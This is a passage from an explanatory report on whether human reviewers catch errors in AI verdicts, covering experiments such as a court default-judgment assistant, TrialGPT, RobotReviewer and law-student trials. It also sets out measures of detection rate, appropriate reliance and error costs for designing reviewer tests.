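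ChatGPT's answers were always correct in this experiment, so using it more could only help. Hussein Keke and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine overreliance. With a tool that is sometimes wrong, the same extra use could lead people to repeat its errors.

Ashktorab and colleagues studied a task closer to document review. They had 34 people write answers to employees' questions from a company document, with suggestions from a language model, some of which contained invented information. Depending on the condition, people first had to read the document, highlight the relevant text or write their own answer. These steps improved the answers overall but didn't significantly reduce the damage from the invented information.

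Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted. A compliance tool can prevent this mistake by allowing only one verdict per criterion. The group that wrote answers first also used more of the model's text on tasks that didn't require this step, possibly to make up for the earlier effort. If Alder's tool asked for the lawyer's own answer on five criteria, the lawyer might check the other forty less carefully.

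Extra steps can also become routine. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse and mentions doctors who grow tired of alerts.

By recording a lawyer's first answer, a company could also learn how often its tool corrects lawyers and how often it misleads them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes a quiz in which human teams committed to a guess before seeing the guesses of two AI systems, which let the organisers tell how the AI changed each team's decision.

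On the deletion criterion, asking for the lawyer's answer first would help only if the lawyer had the right text. A lawyer who read clause 8.2 alone would answer "satisfied", and the tool's matching verdict would look like confirmation. The tool should therefore first show every passage that might matter, including those from its search for contrary evidence, then ask for an answer, and then reveal its verdict. Because this takes longer, it makes most sense for criteria where a missed violation would be expensive.

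### A case for and against

A tool could also give evidence for and against each possible conclusion, without recommending one, and leave the decision to the person. Warren and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by Tim Miller, called evaluative AI.

Experiments with two-sided arguments have had discouraging results. In Si and colleagues' experiment, these arguments reduced overreliance but made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right. In Jain and colleagues' study, people who saw two opposing outputs were significantly less accurate than those who saw only search results and quotations.

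In both studies, though, the model had to argue for a side that was wrong. A display that shows only passages from the agreement, such as the clauses for and against the deletion verdict side by side, gives the model less opportunity to invent support.

Written arguments suit the security criterion better, because lawyers could reasonably disagree about it. One argument could be that Annex A includes encrypted connections and a yearly penetration test, and the other that it doesn't mention encryption for stored sick-leave records. The lawyer would see what the disagreement was about before choosing a side. None of these experiments tested that use, since their questions had definite answers.

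### One confirmation per criterion or per document

The experiments on evidence and explanations asked people to decide on each item separately, and did not compare this with a single approval for the whole document. The choice between the two depends mostly on time and on the kind of error the company wants to avoid.

Confirming each verdict separately makes the reviewer look at every one and records who accepted what. It also takes time, and a lawyer under pressure would soon start clicking without reading. Amaral and colleagues list 45 requirements for data-processing agreements, and people in the CSIRO experiment needed 33 seconds per correct judgement with three passages. At that pace, 45 confirmations would take about 25 minutes, only slightly less than the 30 minutes that Amaral and colleagues estimate for reviewing an agreement by hand.

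Approving all the verdicts at once is faster, but a wrong one can go unnoticed among many right ones. A reasonable compromise is to group only the verdicts for which the tool found a clear supporting passage and a separate search found no evidence against them. The lawyer would confirm the rest one at a time.

Some checks, such as reading the annexes for conflicts, apply to the whole document and need one confirmation rather than one per criterion.

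### What practitioners in regulated industries want

People who have to defend a tool's output to a regulator tend to ask for both forms. For *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers from industries such as aerospace, medical devices and energy. All ten had used AI tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams, and three had stopped using them.

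They considered automatic source tracing the most important improvement. One imagined clicking on part of a diagram to see why the tool had put it there and which requirement it came from. They also wanted justifications specific to their field. An engineer in industrial automation gave the example of a tool that suggests removing a redundant step as inefficient, even though the relevant standard requires it for safety. Another common request was a report linking each output to the standards it had to meet.

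Without these features, the engineers checked the diagrams by hand. One reported that a design phase planned for two weeks took nearly six. They blamed the lack of explanations, but some of that work would probably remain even with good explanations, because those need checking too.

The interviews show what ten people wanted from a different kind of tool, which can differ from what would help them catch errors. Kim and colleagues' participants gave their highest justification ratings to right answers that came with both an explanation and sources, and nearly as high ratings to wrong answers in the same format. Yet they caught more errors when answers came with sources alone. The engineers' first choice, tracing output to its source, fits the experimental evidence better than their wish for more justification does.

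Their most serious complaints were about omissions. A medical-device engineer said the tool had left out a requirement that the system should pause, without any warning. A link from the diagram back to the requirements can't reveal this, because there is no element in the diagram to click on. Some of the engineers therefore looked for unmatched requirements in a traceability matrix, a table that matches the requirements to the parts of the diagram.

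A contract tool could offer the same view in reverse by listing, next to each clause and annex paragraph, the criteria for which it had considered that text. Clause 8.2 would be labelled "deletion". Paragraph 4 of Annex B, which the tool had overlooked, would have no label, so a lawyer scrolling through the agreement would see an unlabelled sentence about keeping employee records for seven years.

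## Trials with trained reviewers

Law students, doctors and medical researchers have tried such tools on work close to their own, unlike the online workers in the earlier experiments. They usually finished faster with the tools than without them, and were about as accurate or somewhat more accurate. But none of these trials reported what share of the tools' errors the reviewers caught.

### A court that checks debt cases

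When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without a trial. Defendants respond in fewer than 9 per cent of debt collection cases in California, so the court is often the only one looking for faults in the paperwork. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court handle as many as 30,000 of these requests a year and have a few minutes for each. Many plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. California law sets requirements for debt buyers' filings, and a filing that fails any of them can't receive a default judgment.

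Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, audited 100 debt-buyer cases in which a California court had granted default judgment. In 37 of them, the plaintiff should first have had to correct an error. Four more justified only a smaller sum, and another four should have failed altogether, for example because the plaintiff had sued too late. Working with the court, the researchers then built a "Default Assistant" that checks seven requirements:

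| Requirement | What the reviewer has to establish |
|---|---|
| Request matches complaint | The request for judgment asks for no more money or interest than the original complaint, and for fees or costs only if the complaint did |
| Agreement to the debt | The complaint includes a contract, or a monthly statement recording a purchase, payment or balance transfer |
| Sworn declaration | Someone with personal knowledge of the business records signed a declaration under penalty of perjury |
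| Charge-off balance | The complaint states what the debtor owed when the lender wrote off the debt, and a sworn declaration supports the figure |
| Last payment and time limit | The complaint states the date of the last payment, a sworn declaration supports it, and the plaintiff sued within four years of it |
| Debtor's address | The complaint gives the debtor's name and last known address, and a sworn declaration supports the address |
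| Chain of title | The complaint names every later buyer of the debt, with addresses, and a sworn declaration supports the chain |

A case file averages about 55 pages, and some are scans. The assistant uses OCR to turn each page into text, keeping its tables and headings. For every sub-requirement, it retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that best match a search query. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then copies the quotations and tables it needs to decide the question. Ordinary software looks for each of these in the original file, replaces the model's copy with the source text and discards whatever it can't find.

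The assistant selects quotations first, and the model writes its answer only after this check. The answer is a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining passages. A requirement fails if any of its sub-requirements fails. The reviewer sees the recommendation, explanation and quotations together, and each citation opens the original page, with the passage highlighted where possible.

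To test the assistant, Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session. It began with 80 minutes of training, which included practice on real cases. The researchers had designed the training with one of the court's research attorneys. They then randomly split the students into two groups. Both had the same checklist, case files and ten-minute limit per case, but only one had the assistant. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a revised version of the paper, justifies using students on the grounds that many become court clerks and that the Los Angeles court is considering giving this work to clerks.

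The correct answers came from law student research assistants, who spent an average of 14 minutes on each case. Three of them assessed every case independently, and the majority answer counted as correct.

### Fewer wrong rejections

The assistant raised average accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, from about 88 to 93 per cent, and cut the time per requirement by 12.6 seconds, or 25.9 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant. The comparison covers 217 case evaluations per group, or 434 in total. If all 66 students had evaluated twelve cases each, there would have been 792 evaluations, and the paper doesn't explain why there were fewer.

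In the table below, recall is the share of defects that students rejected, and precision is the share of their rejections that were justified. Each cell gives the figure for students without the assistant, then for students with it.

| Requirement | Defects | Recall | Precision | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 35 | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.42 to 0.59 | 33% |
| Debtor's address | 24 | 0.75 to 0.67 | 0.42 to 0.59 | 31% |
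| Request matches complaint | 19 | 0.58 to 0.95 | 0.44 to 0.47 | 23% |
| Charge-off balance | 17 | 0.82 to 0.76 | 0.34 to 0.57 | 30% |
| Chain of title | 9 | 0.56 to 0.56 | 0.17 to 0.28 | 19% |
| Agreement to the debt | 1 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.08 to 0.20 | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | None to find | All rejections wrong | 30% |

Each group made 1,519 decisions (217 evaluations of seven requirements). At these rates, students got about 178 decisions wrong without the assistant and about 103 with it. Of the 75 errors avoided, about 69 were rejections of sound filings and only 6 were missed defects. Students caught 81 of the 105 defects without the assistant and 87 with it.

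The whole gain in detection came from one requirement, that the request match the complaint. Students without the assistant caught 11 of the 19 mismatches, and students with it caught 18. On the other six requirements together, students caught 70 of 86 defects without the assistant and 69 with it. Recall fell by two cases for the debtor's address and by one for the charge-off balance, which could easily be chance.

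Mismatches are probably easy to overlook because the reviewer has to compare figures in two documents. But students with the assistant also wrongly rejected about 20 filings on this requirement, up from 14, so their accuracy hardly changed.

A missed defect can lead to deductions from a defendant's wages for a debt that the plaintiff never proved, while a wrong rejection usually means the plaintiff has to file again. The share of cases that students rejected rose from 79 to 86 per cent where a defect was serious enough to bar judgment, and fell from 88 to 86 per cent where the plaintiff could correct the fault by amending the complaint.

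The students who had the assistant achieved complementary performance, but were only slightly more accurate than the assistant itself. They scored 93.2 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent for a student who accepted every recommendation without opening a page. By the same kind of calculation, the assistant alone would have made about 114 errors, 11 more than the students who used it. The students beat it on four requirements, equalled it on two and did worse on the matching of request and complaint.

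Worledge and colleagues suggest that the students and the assistant made different errors and corrected each other. That probably happened in some cases, but the published figures don't show how many of the assistant's errors the students overturned.

The trial also can't show which part of the display helped, because the recommendation, explanation and citations always appeared together. Students with the assistant had two extra facts in a sidebar, the original lender and the account number, which the AI had found. Time savings were largest, at 30 to 33 per cent, on the four requirements where reviewers had to search many pages for a specific fact. On the agreement to the debt, where the evidence is in a predictable place, the saving was small and not significant. This pattern is equally consistent with the citations sparing students the search and with students accepting the recommendations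 on those requirements without searching.

Results in the real court could be better or worse. In a sample of 100 requests, the court had rejected none on these requirements, although six had defects serious enough to bar judgment. The students were much stricter even without help, perhaps because they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while court staff may have only four. The assistant could therefore help the court find many more defects than it helped the students find. But staff with so little time might check its recommendations less carefully. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court before any permanent use.

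One bias test, which any buyer could copy, replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that suggest a particular race and gender, and ran each case eight times. Average accuracy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between groups. Most of these requirements are about facts in the file, so a model has less room for bias than it would in a lending decision.

### Matching patients to clinical trials

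Doctors face a similar task when they look for a clinical trial that a patient could join. Each trial has inclusion criteria, which the patient must meet, and exclusion criteria, which the patient must not meet. *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes TrialGPT, which assesses a patient's notes against every criterion. For each one, it writes an explanation, then lists the numbers of the relevant sentences in the notes, then assigns a label such as "included", "not included" or "not enough information".

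Three physicians rated TrialGPT's output on 1,015 patient-criterion pairs. They judged 87.8 per cent of the explanations correct, 9.7 per cent partly correct and 2.6 per cent incorrect. TrialGPT found 87.9 per cent of the relevant sentences, and 90.1 per cent of the sentences it listed were relevant. Its labels were right 87.3 per cent of the time, close to the individual physicians' 88.7 to 90.0 per cent.

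These ratings are good for a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models would probably do better. But the patient notes averaged only 89 words, and GPT-4 still missed an eighth of the relevant sentences. This suggests that it would have struggled with a full medical record, which Jin and colleagues did not test.

TrialGPT had the most trouble when the notes left out information. It recognised every case in which a patient clearly met an exclusion criterion, but when the patient didn't, it often confused "not excluded", "not enough information" and "not applicable". If a note doesn't mention pregnancy, for example, the patient may not be pregnant, or nobody may have asked. Jin and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the incorrect outputs to labels with unclear or overlapping definitions. A compliance tool with several kinds of "unclear" would need to define each one for both its reviewers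 and the model.

In a separate test of speed, two doctors screened six invented patients, based on real referrals, for six cancer trials. Each doctor used TrialGPT for half of the 36 patient-trial pairs and worked without it for the other half, so that every pair was screened once with it and once without. TrialGPT reduced the average screening time by 42.6 per cent. One doctor averaged 32.7 seconds with it and 57.5 without it, and the other averaged 37.8 and 65.4.

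The doctors' decisions were right in 97.2 per cent of cases with TrialGPT (35 of 36) and 91.7 per cent without it (33 of 36). This difference is far too small to show that accuracy improved, and two doctors are too few to represent the profession. As in the court study, they saw labels, explanations and sentence locations together, so it isn't clear which of these saved the time.

### Highlighted support for judging medical studies

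Researchers who write systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a medical question, must judge how much each study's design could have distorted its results. They answer a standard list of questions, such as whether patients could tell which treatment they were getting, and normally record a passage from the article to support each answer. The task therefore closely resembles criterion-by-criterion compliance checking.

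RobotReviewer, an older machine-learning system, suggests answers to four of these questions and highlights supporting passages in the article, but it doesn't write explanations. Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues tested it in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (2019) with 41 volunteers, two-thirds of whom had completed at least five systematic reviews. Each volunteer assessed two articles with suggestions and two without, in random order.

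The volunteers were 25 per cent faster with the suggestions after adjustment for differences between people (95 per cent interval 8 to 38 per cent). The unadjusted averages, 755 and 824 seconds, differ by only 8 per cent. The adjusted analysis used logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of a few very long sessions.

The volunteers left 91 per cent of the suggested judgements unchanged, but they edited or replaced 38 per cent of the highlights. Soboczenski and colleagues take the edits, and the 12 minutes volunteers still spent on each article, as signs that the volunteers were checking the suggestions properly. This is plausible for the highlights, but the judgements are harder to interpret because the researchers compared the suggested judgements only with the volunteers' final versions, not with correct answers.

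The volunteers changed 27 of the 328 judgements. If 9 per cent of the suggestions had been wrong, those changes could have corrected nearly every error. If 20 per cent had been wrong, the changes could have corrected at most 41 per cent of the roughly 66 errors. One volunteer saw a "risk that reviewers would only focus on suggested text, not full text".

*Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022) reports a larger test on reviews already under way. Two people normally assess each study, and the researchers chose at random which of them received a form that RobotReviewer had filled in. Assessments were 88.8 per cent accurate with the filled-in form and 90.2 per cent accurate with a blank one. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 9.3 percentage points worse with the filled-in form to 6.5 points better, which met the trial's standard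 for "noninferior", meaning not unacceptably worse.

The filled-in form saved 1.4 minutes on average, but the interval runs from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes lost. Only seven of the fifteen teams finished, which partly explains the uncertainty. The 25 per cent saving among volunteers may therefore not hold in everyday work.

Language models now do the same job and can give reasons. A 2024 study of ChatGPT and Claude by Lai, Ge and colleagues, which *Applied Clinical Trials* reported on, concluded that researchers could correct "nearly all errors" by reading the models' reasons and comparing several assessments. Comparing assessments may have helped as much as reading the reasons, since a disagreement between two models means at least one is wrong.

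Some reviewers give their own answer before seeing the model's. For *Impact of nutritional factors on the pharmacokinetics of ADHD medication*, one researcher rated every study without seeing the ratings from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then returned to the articles wherever the two disagreed. The two human raters for *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition* also finished their assessments before looking at those from several Claude models. This keeps the model from influencing the first judgement, but it loses most of the time savings. It also directs attention only to disagreements, so reviewers miss any error they share with the model.

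### Highlighted legal complaints

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested highlights and written text separately, which the court study did not do. They gave 206 students from nine American law schools three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and asked factual questions about each. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary of the complaint, some saw AI highlighting in its text, and others saw both or neither.

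Students with highlighting alone took 941 seconds on average, 30 per cent less than the 1,338 seconds taken by students without help. The summary alone saved no time, and students who had both were slower than those who had only the highlighting. Accuracy was between 85 and 88 per cent in every group, with no significant differences.

The result favours marked source text over added text, but it doesn't settle the choice between evidence spans and justifications. The summary described the whole lawsuit in one sentence and didn't address the questions, so a justification for each criterion might have worked better. The highlights were meant to show which source text influenced the summary, and Nielsen and colleagues wrote their questions without regard to the highlights.

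It is therefore surprising that the highlights helped at all. Students with highlighting were faster, but the researchers could not establish why. These students were no more likely to answer a question correctly when the answer was highlighted, and their wrong answers followed the same pattern as everyone else's.

A related 2023 analysis by the same team examined whether highlights draw readers away from the rest of a document. Students spent the same share of their time on each section with or without highlights. However, they had to answer questions about the whole text, and a lawyer asked only to confirm a verdict has less reason to keep reading.

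The experiment couldn't measure whether students caught the AI's errors, because it included none. Two attorneys had rated the summaries of 100 complaints, and the researchers chose only from the 58 that both considered ready to publish. If a summary had misstated the case, or the highlights had skipped a decisive paragraph, the students might have been just as fast but less accurate.

In an earlier test of the same model by Norkute and colleagues (2021), two legally trained employees checked AI-written summaries of complaints for errors and style. Influence highlights cut their average time from 148 to 83 seconds, while highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary saved no time. The employees said the influence highlights increased their trust in the summaries. Because they had to bring every summary up to an acceptable standard, the researchers had no separate measure of how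 many mistakes the employees missed. The increases in speed and trust could therefore reflect either a good aid or overreliance.

### When a model's reasons change an expert's mind

Written reasons can help experts find their own mistakes. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) studied the first stage of a systematic review, in which researchers read titles and abstracts to decide which papers to keep. They compared their own decisions on more than 1,000 papers from six software engineering reviews with those of language models, which gave a short rationale for each decision.

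The researchers analysed 108 disagreements and attributed five to human error, one of them tentatively. In these cases, a researcher read the model's rationale, noticed something they had overlooked, and changed the decision. For example, two researchers had rejected a paper on time pressure and improvisation in a software team, although their review was about time pressure. Both models had correctly kept the paper.

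In the other 103 cases, the researchers attributed the disagreement to something else, such as an unclear criterion, a vague abstract or a mistake by the model. They were judging decisions they had already made themselves, so they seem unlikely to have deferred to the models too easily and may have blamed them too often. Nobody examined the papers on which the researchers and models agreed, and some of those decisions may also have been wrong.

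The rationales sometimes contradicted the decisions. One exclusion criterion was "The task studied is not a software development task." Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly described a paper correctly but then applied this criterion incorrectly, probably because of the word "not". A reader who checked only the rationale against the abstract would have missed the error. Rewording the criterion without a negative might prevent this, and so might using fixed code to convert the model's answers into a decision.

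Other disagreements arose because the model and the researcher interpreted a criterion differently. One model classified a study at Volvo Trucks as outside the "software industry", while the researcher counted any company that develops software. The rationale showed this difference immediately, which a highlighted sentence about Volvo Trucks would not have done. Written reasons are therefore useful when the reviewer and the tool differ on how to apply a rule rather than on the facts, as could easily happen with the security criterion in Alder's agreement.

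### What expertise changes

Reviewers need some knowledge of the field to check a tool's verdicts at all. Before recruiting law students, Nielsen and colleagues tried their task on online workers. Although they were offered pay for good performance, the workers were rarely right, finished very quickly and barely scrolled through the documents. The law students, who received a flat fee, answered more than 85 per cent of the same kind of question correctly.

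Experts also gain less from help. In a study of law exams that Nielsen and colleagues summarise, Choi and Schwarcz found that a language model helped weaker students more than stronger ones and may have harmed the strongest. Similarly, in the DeepMind experiments, quotations stopped making a significant difference once raters had more practice. A display that works well for trainees could slow down or mislead senior lawyers, so a company should test it on both groups.

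Professionals may rely on a tool too much, but they may also ignore it. Nielsen and colleagues cite research on scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. By one estimate, about half of the practitioners who had to use such tools used them only as a formality and often decided against the score. Another study found that the scores' effect on decisions faded over time. Those scores came without evidence, and professionals may respond differently to a quotation they can check. Still, a four-hour trial isn't enough to predict how a lawyer will use a tool after a year.

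Law students are not a perfect substitute for senior lawyers either. Earlier experiments found that students and judges decide cases differently, partly because ideology and legally irrelevant details affect them differently. This difference matters less for finding a payment date than for deciding whether security measures are "appropriate". The court study's results should therefore apply better to Alder's deletion criterion than to its security criterion.

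Training doesn't remove disagreement. *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* notes that many studies have found low agreement between researchers who use the standard list of questions on bias, though intensive training may improve it. Even the research assistants in the court study, who followed detailed written guidelines, agreed on the last payment and time limit in only 85 per cent of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56.

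Expertise also does not make up for a lack of time. Court staff have often worked for months and handled hundreds of cases, while the students had 80 minutes of training. Yet the court rejected none of the six requests with serious defects on the requirements the researchers checked.

Experience might help reviewers most in finding evidence that the tool doesn't display. A lawyer who has reviewed many payroll contracts may know that storage periods often appear in a schedule at the back, so they may open Annex B even when the tool cites only clause 8.2. None of these trials tested this, because they didn't record whether reviewers looked for passages that the tool had missed.

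## Testing whether reviewers catch a tool's errors

None of the trials with professionals, including the default-judgment trial, reported a detection rate, so a company that wants to know how often its reviewers catch the tool's errors has to measure it. The test requires documents with known answers, some wrong verdicts, and an hour or two of each reviewer's time.

### A test with the company's own reviewers

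The test could run like this:

1. Two experts decide every criterion in each test document without the tool and note the passages that settle it. A third expert resolves their disagreements. If the experts still can't agree on a criterion, as might happen with Tarn's security measures, it doesn't count towards the detection rate.
2. The company runs the tool on the documents and keeps its real errors. If there are too few, the company adds seeded errors, which are wrong verdicts put in on purpose. Some should be false "satisfied" verdicts and others false "not satisfied" ones, each with a justification and evidence in the tool's usual style.
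3. Chance decides which reviewer sees which document with which display. Nobody sees the same document twice.
4. Reviewers work at their normal pace with their normal instructions. They know that some verdicts may be wrong, but not how many.
5. The software records each decision, how long it took, and which passages the reviewer opened.
6. For each display and each kind of criterion, the company calculates the detection rate, the share of right verdicts that reviewers overturned, and the time per verdict.

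With only a few reviewers, each should use every display, with a different set of documents for each one and in random order, so that one unusually strict person affects all the displays equally. With many reviewers, it is safer to give each display to a separate group, because people carry what they learn from one display to the next. For this reason, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) left out studies that gave the same people several displays.

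The test should also follow the order of steps that reviewers will use at work. Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the tool's shows how the tool changes their minds. But *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) points out that people may cling to their first answer, and that many real workflows don't ask for one.

### Why trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes

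Asking reviewers whether they like a tool, or checking whether they can predict its output, is much easier than testing whether they catch its errors. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both shortcuts in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They used pictures of 24 plates of food and a simulated AI that decided whether each plate's fat content was above a certain level. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the plates. It explained its decisions by showing either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

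In one experiment, 183 people guessed what the AI would decide. In another, 65 people saw its decision with an explanation and judged the fat content themselves.

| Result | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people guessing the AI's decision | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people judging the food | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

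People judging the food preferred the ingredient list, trusted it more and found it more helpful, yet they caught fewer errors with it. Anyone choosing between the displays by satisfaction survey would have chosen the worse one. People doing the guessing task happened to prefer the better display, but they guessed equally well with both (64 per cent), so their scores did not show that one display helped people catch more errors. Guessing also forces people to study the explanation, which they may not do when making their own decision.

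Asking people to think aloud during a test can change the result. When 11 people did the food task while talking through their reasoning, most preferred the similar plates, as in the guessing experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that speaking aloud made them think harder. If a company observes its lawyers and asks them to comment on each verdict, they may therefore review more carefully than they will later.

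Later studies have found that trust ratings predict how often people accept a system's output, which isn't the same as accepting it when it is right. In the CSIRO experiment described in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), trust in the model's answers had a correlation of 0.57 with acceptance, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Trust in the passages or explanations did not correlate with acceptance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a weaker correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed it, so their statements accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in how often they did so.

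Reviewers' confidence is not a reliable sign that they have caught a tool's errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote software. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. A lawyer who checks only that each quotation is real could likewise feel sure about the deletion verdict and miss an error in it.

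An overall score for appropriate decisions can also hide a failure to catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but they did not help people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be chance.

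### Published measures of appropriate reliance

"Appropriate reliance" means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, but researchers measure it in several ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, ten of which counted how often people accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. The detection rate and the wrongful overturning rate (the share of right verdicts overturned) measure these errors.

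Another ten studies asked people for their own answer first and counted only the cases in which that answer differed from the AI's. With two possible answers, there are four such cases:

| Reviewer's first answer | Tool's verdict | Reviewer's final answer | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | *p* |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | *q* |
| Right | Wrong | Right | *r* |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | *s* |

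The usual measures are then

relative AI reliance = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

relative self-reliance = *r* / (*r* + *s*).

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines them into an appropriate reliance ratio, which divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice:

[*p* / (*p* + *q*)] / [*s* / (*r* + *s*)].

These measures show whether people correct themselves and resist bad advice, but they leave out every error that the reviewer and the tool share. Suppose a tool gets 50 verdicts wrong. Reviewers start with the right answer on 20 of them and keep it on 16, so their relative self-reliance is 80 per cent. On the other 30, they make the same mistake as the tool and confirm its verdict. Their detection rate is therefore only 16 out of 50, or 32 per cent. A lawyer who has read only clause 8.2 is likely to share the tool's error on the deletion criterion.

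"Overreliance" has more than one definition. Raees and Papangelis divide *s* by the sum of all four counts, so the figure can fall simply because the tool makes fewer mistakes. A buyer should check which denominator a vendor used before comparing two percentages.

When reviewers see the verdict from the start, researchers have to infer how it influenced them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does so by comparing people who received AI advice with a group that worked without it. Such a group is worth including in a company's test too, because it shows whether the tool helps at all. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets a higher standard by comparing people's results with the best result possible from combining their own predictions with the AI's.

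Schoeffer and colleagues propose a measure of reliance quality, *Q*, that needs only three figures: the tool's accuracy *T*, the share of verdicts that reviewers accept *A*, and their final accuracy *F*. If reviewers accept more verdicts than are right, then

*Q* = (*F* + 1 − *T* − *A*) / 2(1 − *A*).

If they accept fewer, but still more than the share that is wrong, the denominator becomes 2(1 − *T*). *Q* runs from 0, the worst possible result at that level of acceptance, to 1, the best.

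Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to spot errors from the willingness to reject. If *D* is the detection rate, *W* the wrongful overturning rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then

*d′* = *z*(*D*) − *z*(*W*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*D*) + *z*(*W*)].

A higher *d′* means that reviewers are better at telling wrong verdicts from right ones, and a higher *c* means that they need more evidence before they reject a verdict. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use this approach to test people working with AI, because a reviewer who rejected every verdict would get a perfect score if only caught errors counted. When someone catches every error or none, *z* is infinite, and the usual remedy is to add half a case to each count.

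Applied to the average results of the CSIRO experiment, the measures disagree about which display was best:

| Measure | Whole document | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Wrongful overturning rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| *Q* | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| *d′* | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| *c* | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

Explanations have the highest *Q* but the lowest detection rate. When reviewers accept too often, *Q* equals the share of their rejections that were justified, so a few correct rejections can produce a high score no matter how many errors the reviewers miss.

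The values of *d′* are nearly the same. By this calculation, people with explanations were almost as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they needed far more doubt before rejecting an answer. Averaging over many people and questions can distort *d′*, so this is only suggestive. A company that found the same pattern could try stricter instructions before redesigning the screen.

### What each kind of mistake costs

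Suppose a tool delivers 1,000 verdicts, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers behave as they did in the CSIRO experiment. The last row multiplies the time per correct judgement in that experiment by 1,000.

| Result | Accept everything | Explanation | Three passages | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left | 50 | 30 | 10 | 13 |
| Right verdicts overturned | 0 | 18 | 151 | 87 |
| Final accuracy | 95% | 95% | 84% | 90% |
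| Reviewing time | None | 7 hours | 9 hours | 13 hours |

Judged by accuracy alone, passages and the whole document are worse than no review, and explanations are barely better. That conclusion holds only if both kinds of mistake cost the same. Let a missed error cost *K* times as much as overturning a right verdict. The total cost is then

*K* × errors left + right verdicts overturned.

With 50 errors, explanations are the cheapest of the three displays until *K* reaches about 4. The whole document is cheapest from there to about 18, and passages are cheapest above that. If *K* is below 0.9, accepting everything costs least. The thresholds move a great deal with the tool's error rate:

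| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Explanation is cheapest below | Passages are cheapest above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | *K* = 22 | *K* = 95 |
| 5% | *K* = 4 | *K* = 18 |
| 10% | *K* = 2 | *K* = 9 |
| 30% | *K* = 0.5 | *K* = 2 |

If Alder considers an unlawful agreement 50 times as bad as an unnecessary question to Tarn, it should choose passages for a tool that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. For a tool that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, it should choose the whole document, because passages would lead to so many more unnecessary questions.

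The right-hand column is much less certain than the other because it depends on the gap between detection rates of 74 and 81 per cent, which could be due to chance. The table also leaves out wage costs, which would be lower with the faster displays, and a company should put its own rates into the calculation. The harm from wrongly overturning a verdict depends on what happens next. If a colleague checks the decision before anyone writes to the supplier, most of these mistakes waste only a few minutes.

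### How many wrong verdicts a test needs

The precision of a detection rate depends on the number of wrong verdicts in the test, and the right ones don't help. For a rate *D* and a margin of error *m*, at 95 per cent confidence, the number needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *D*(1 − *D*) / *m*².

If the rate is near 50 per cent and the company wants to know it to within 10 percentage points, *n* is about 96 wrong verdicts. A tool that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would make that many errors in about 1,900 ordinary verdicts, and experts would have to check every verdict to find them. Seeding avoids most of this work. For instance, a test set of 960 verdicts, 96 of them wrong, is half as long.

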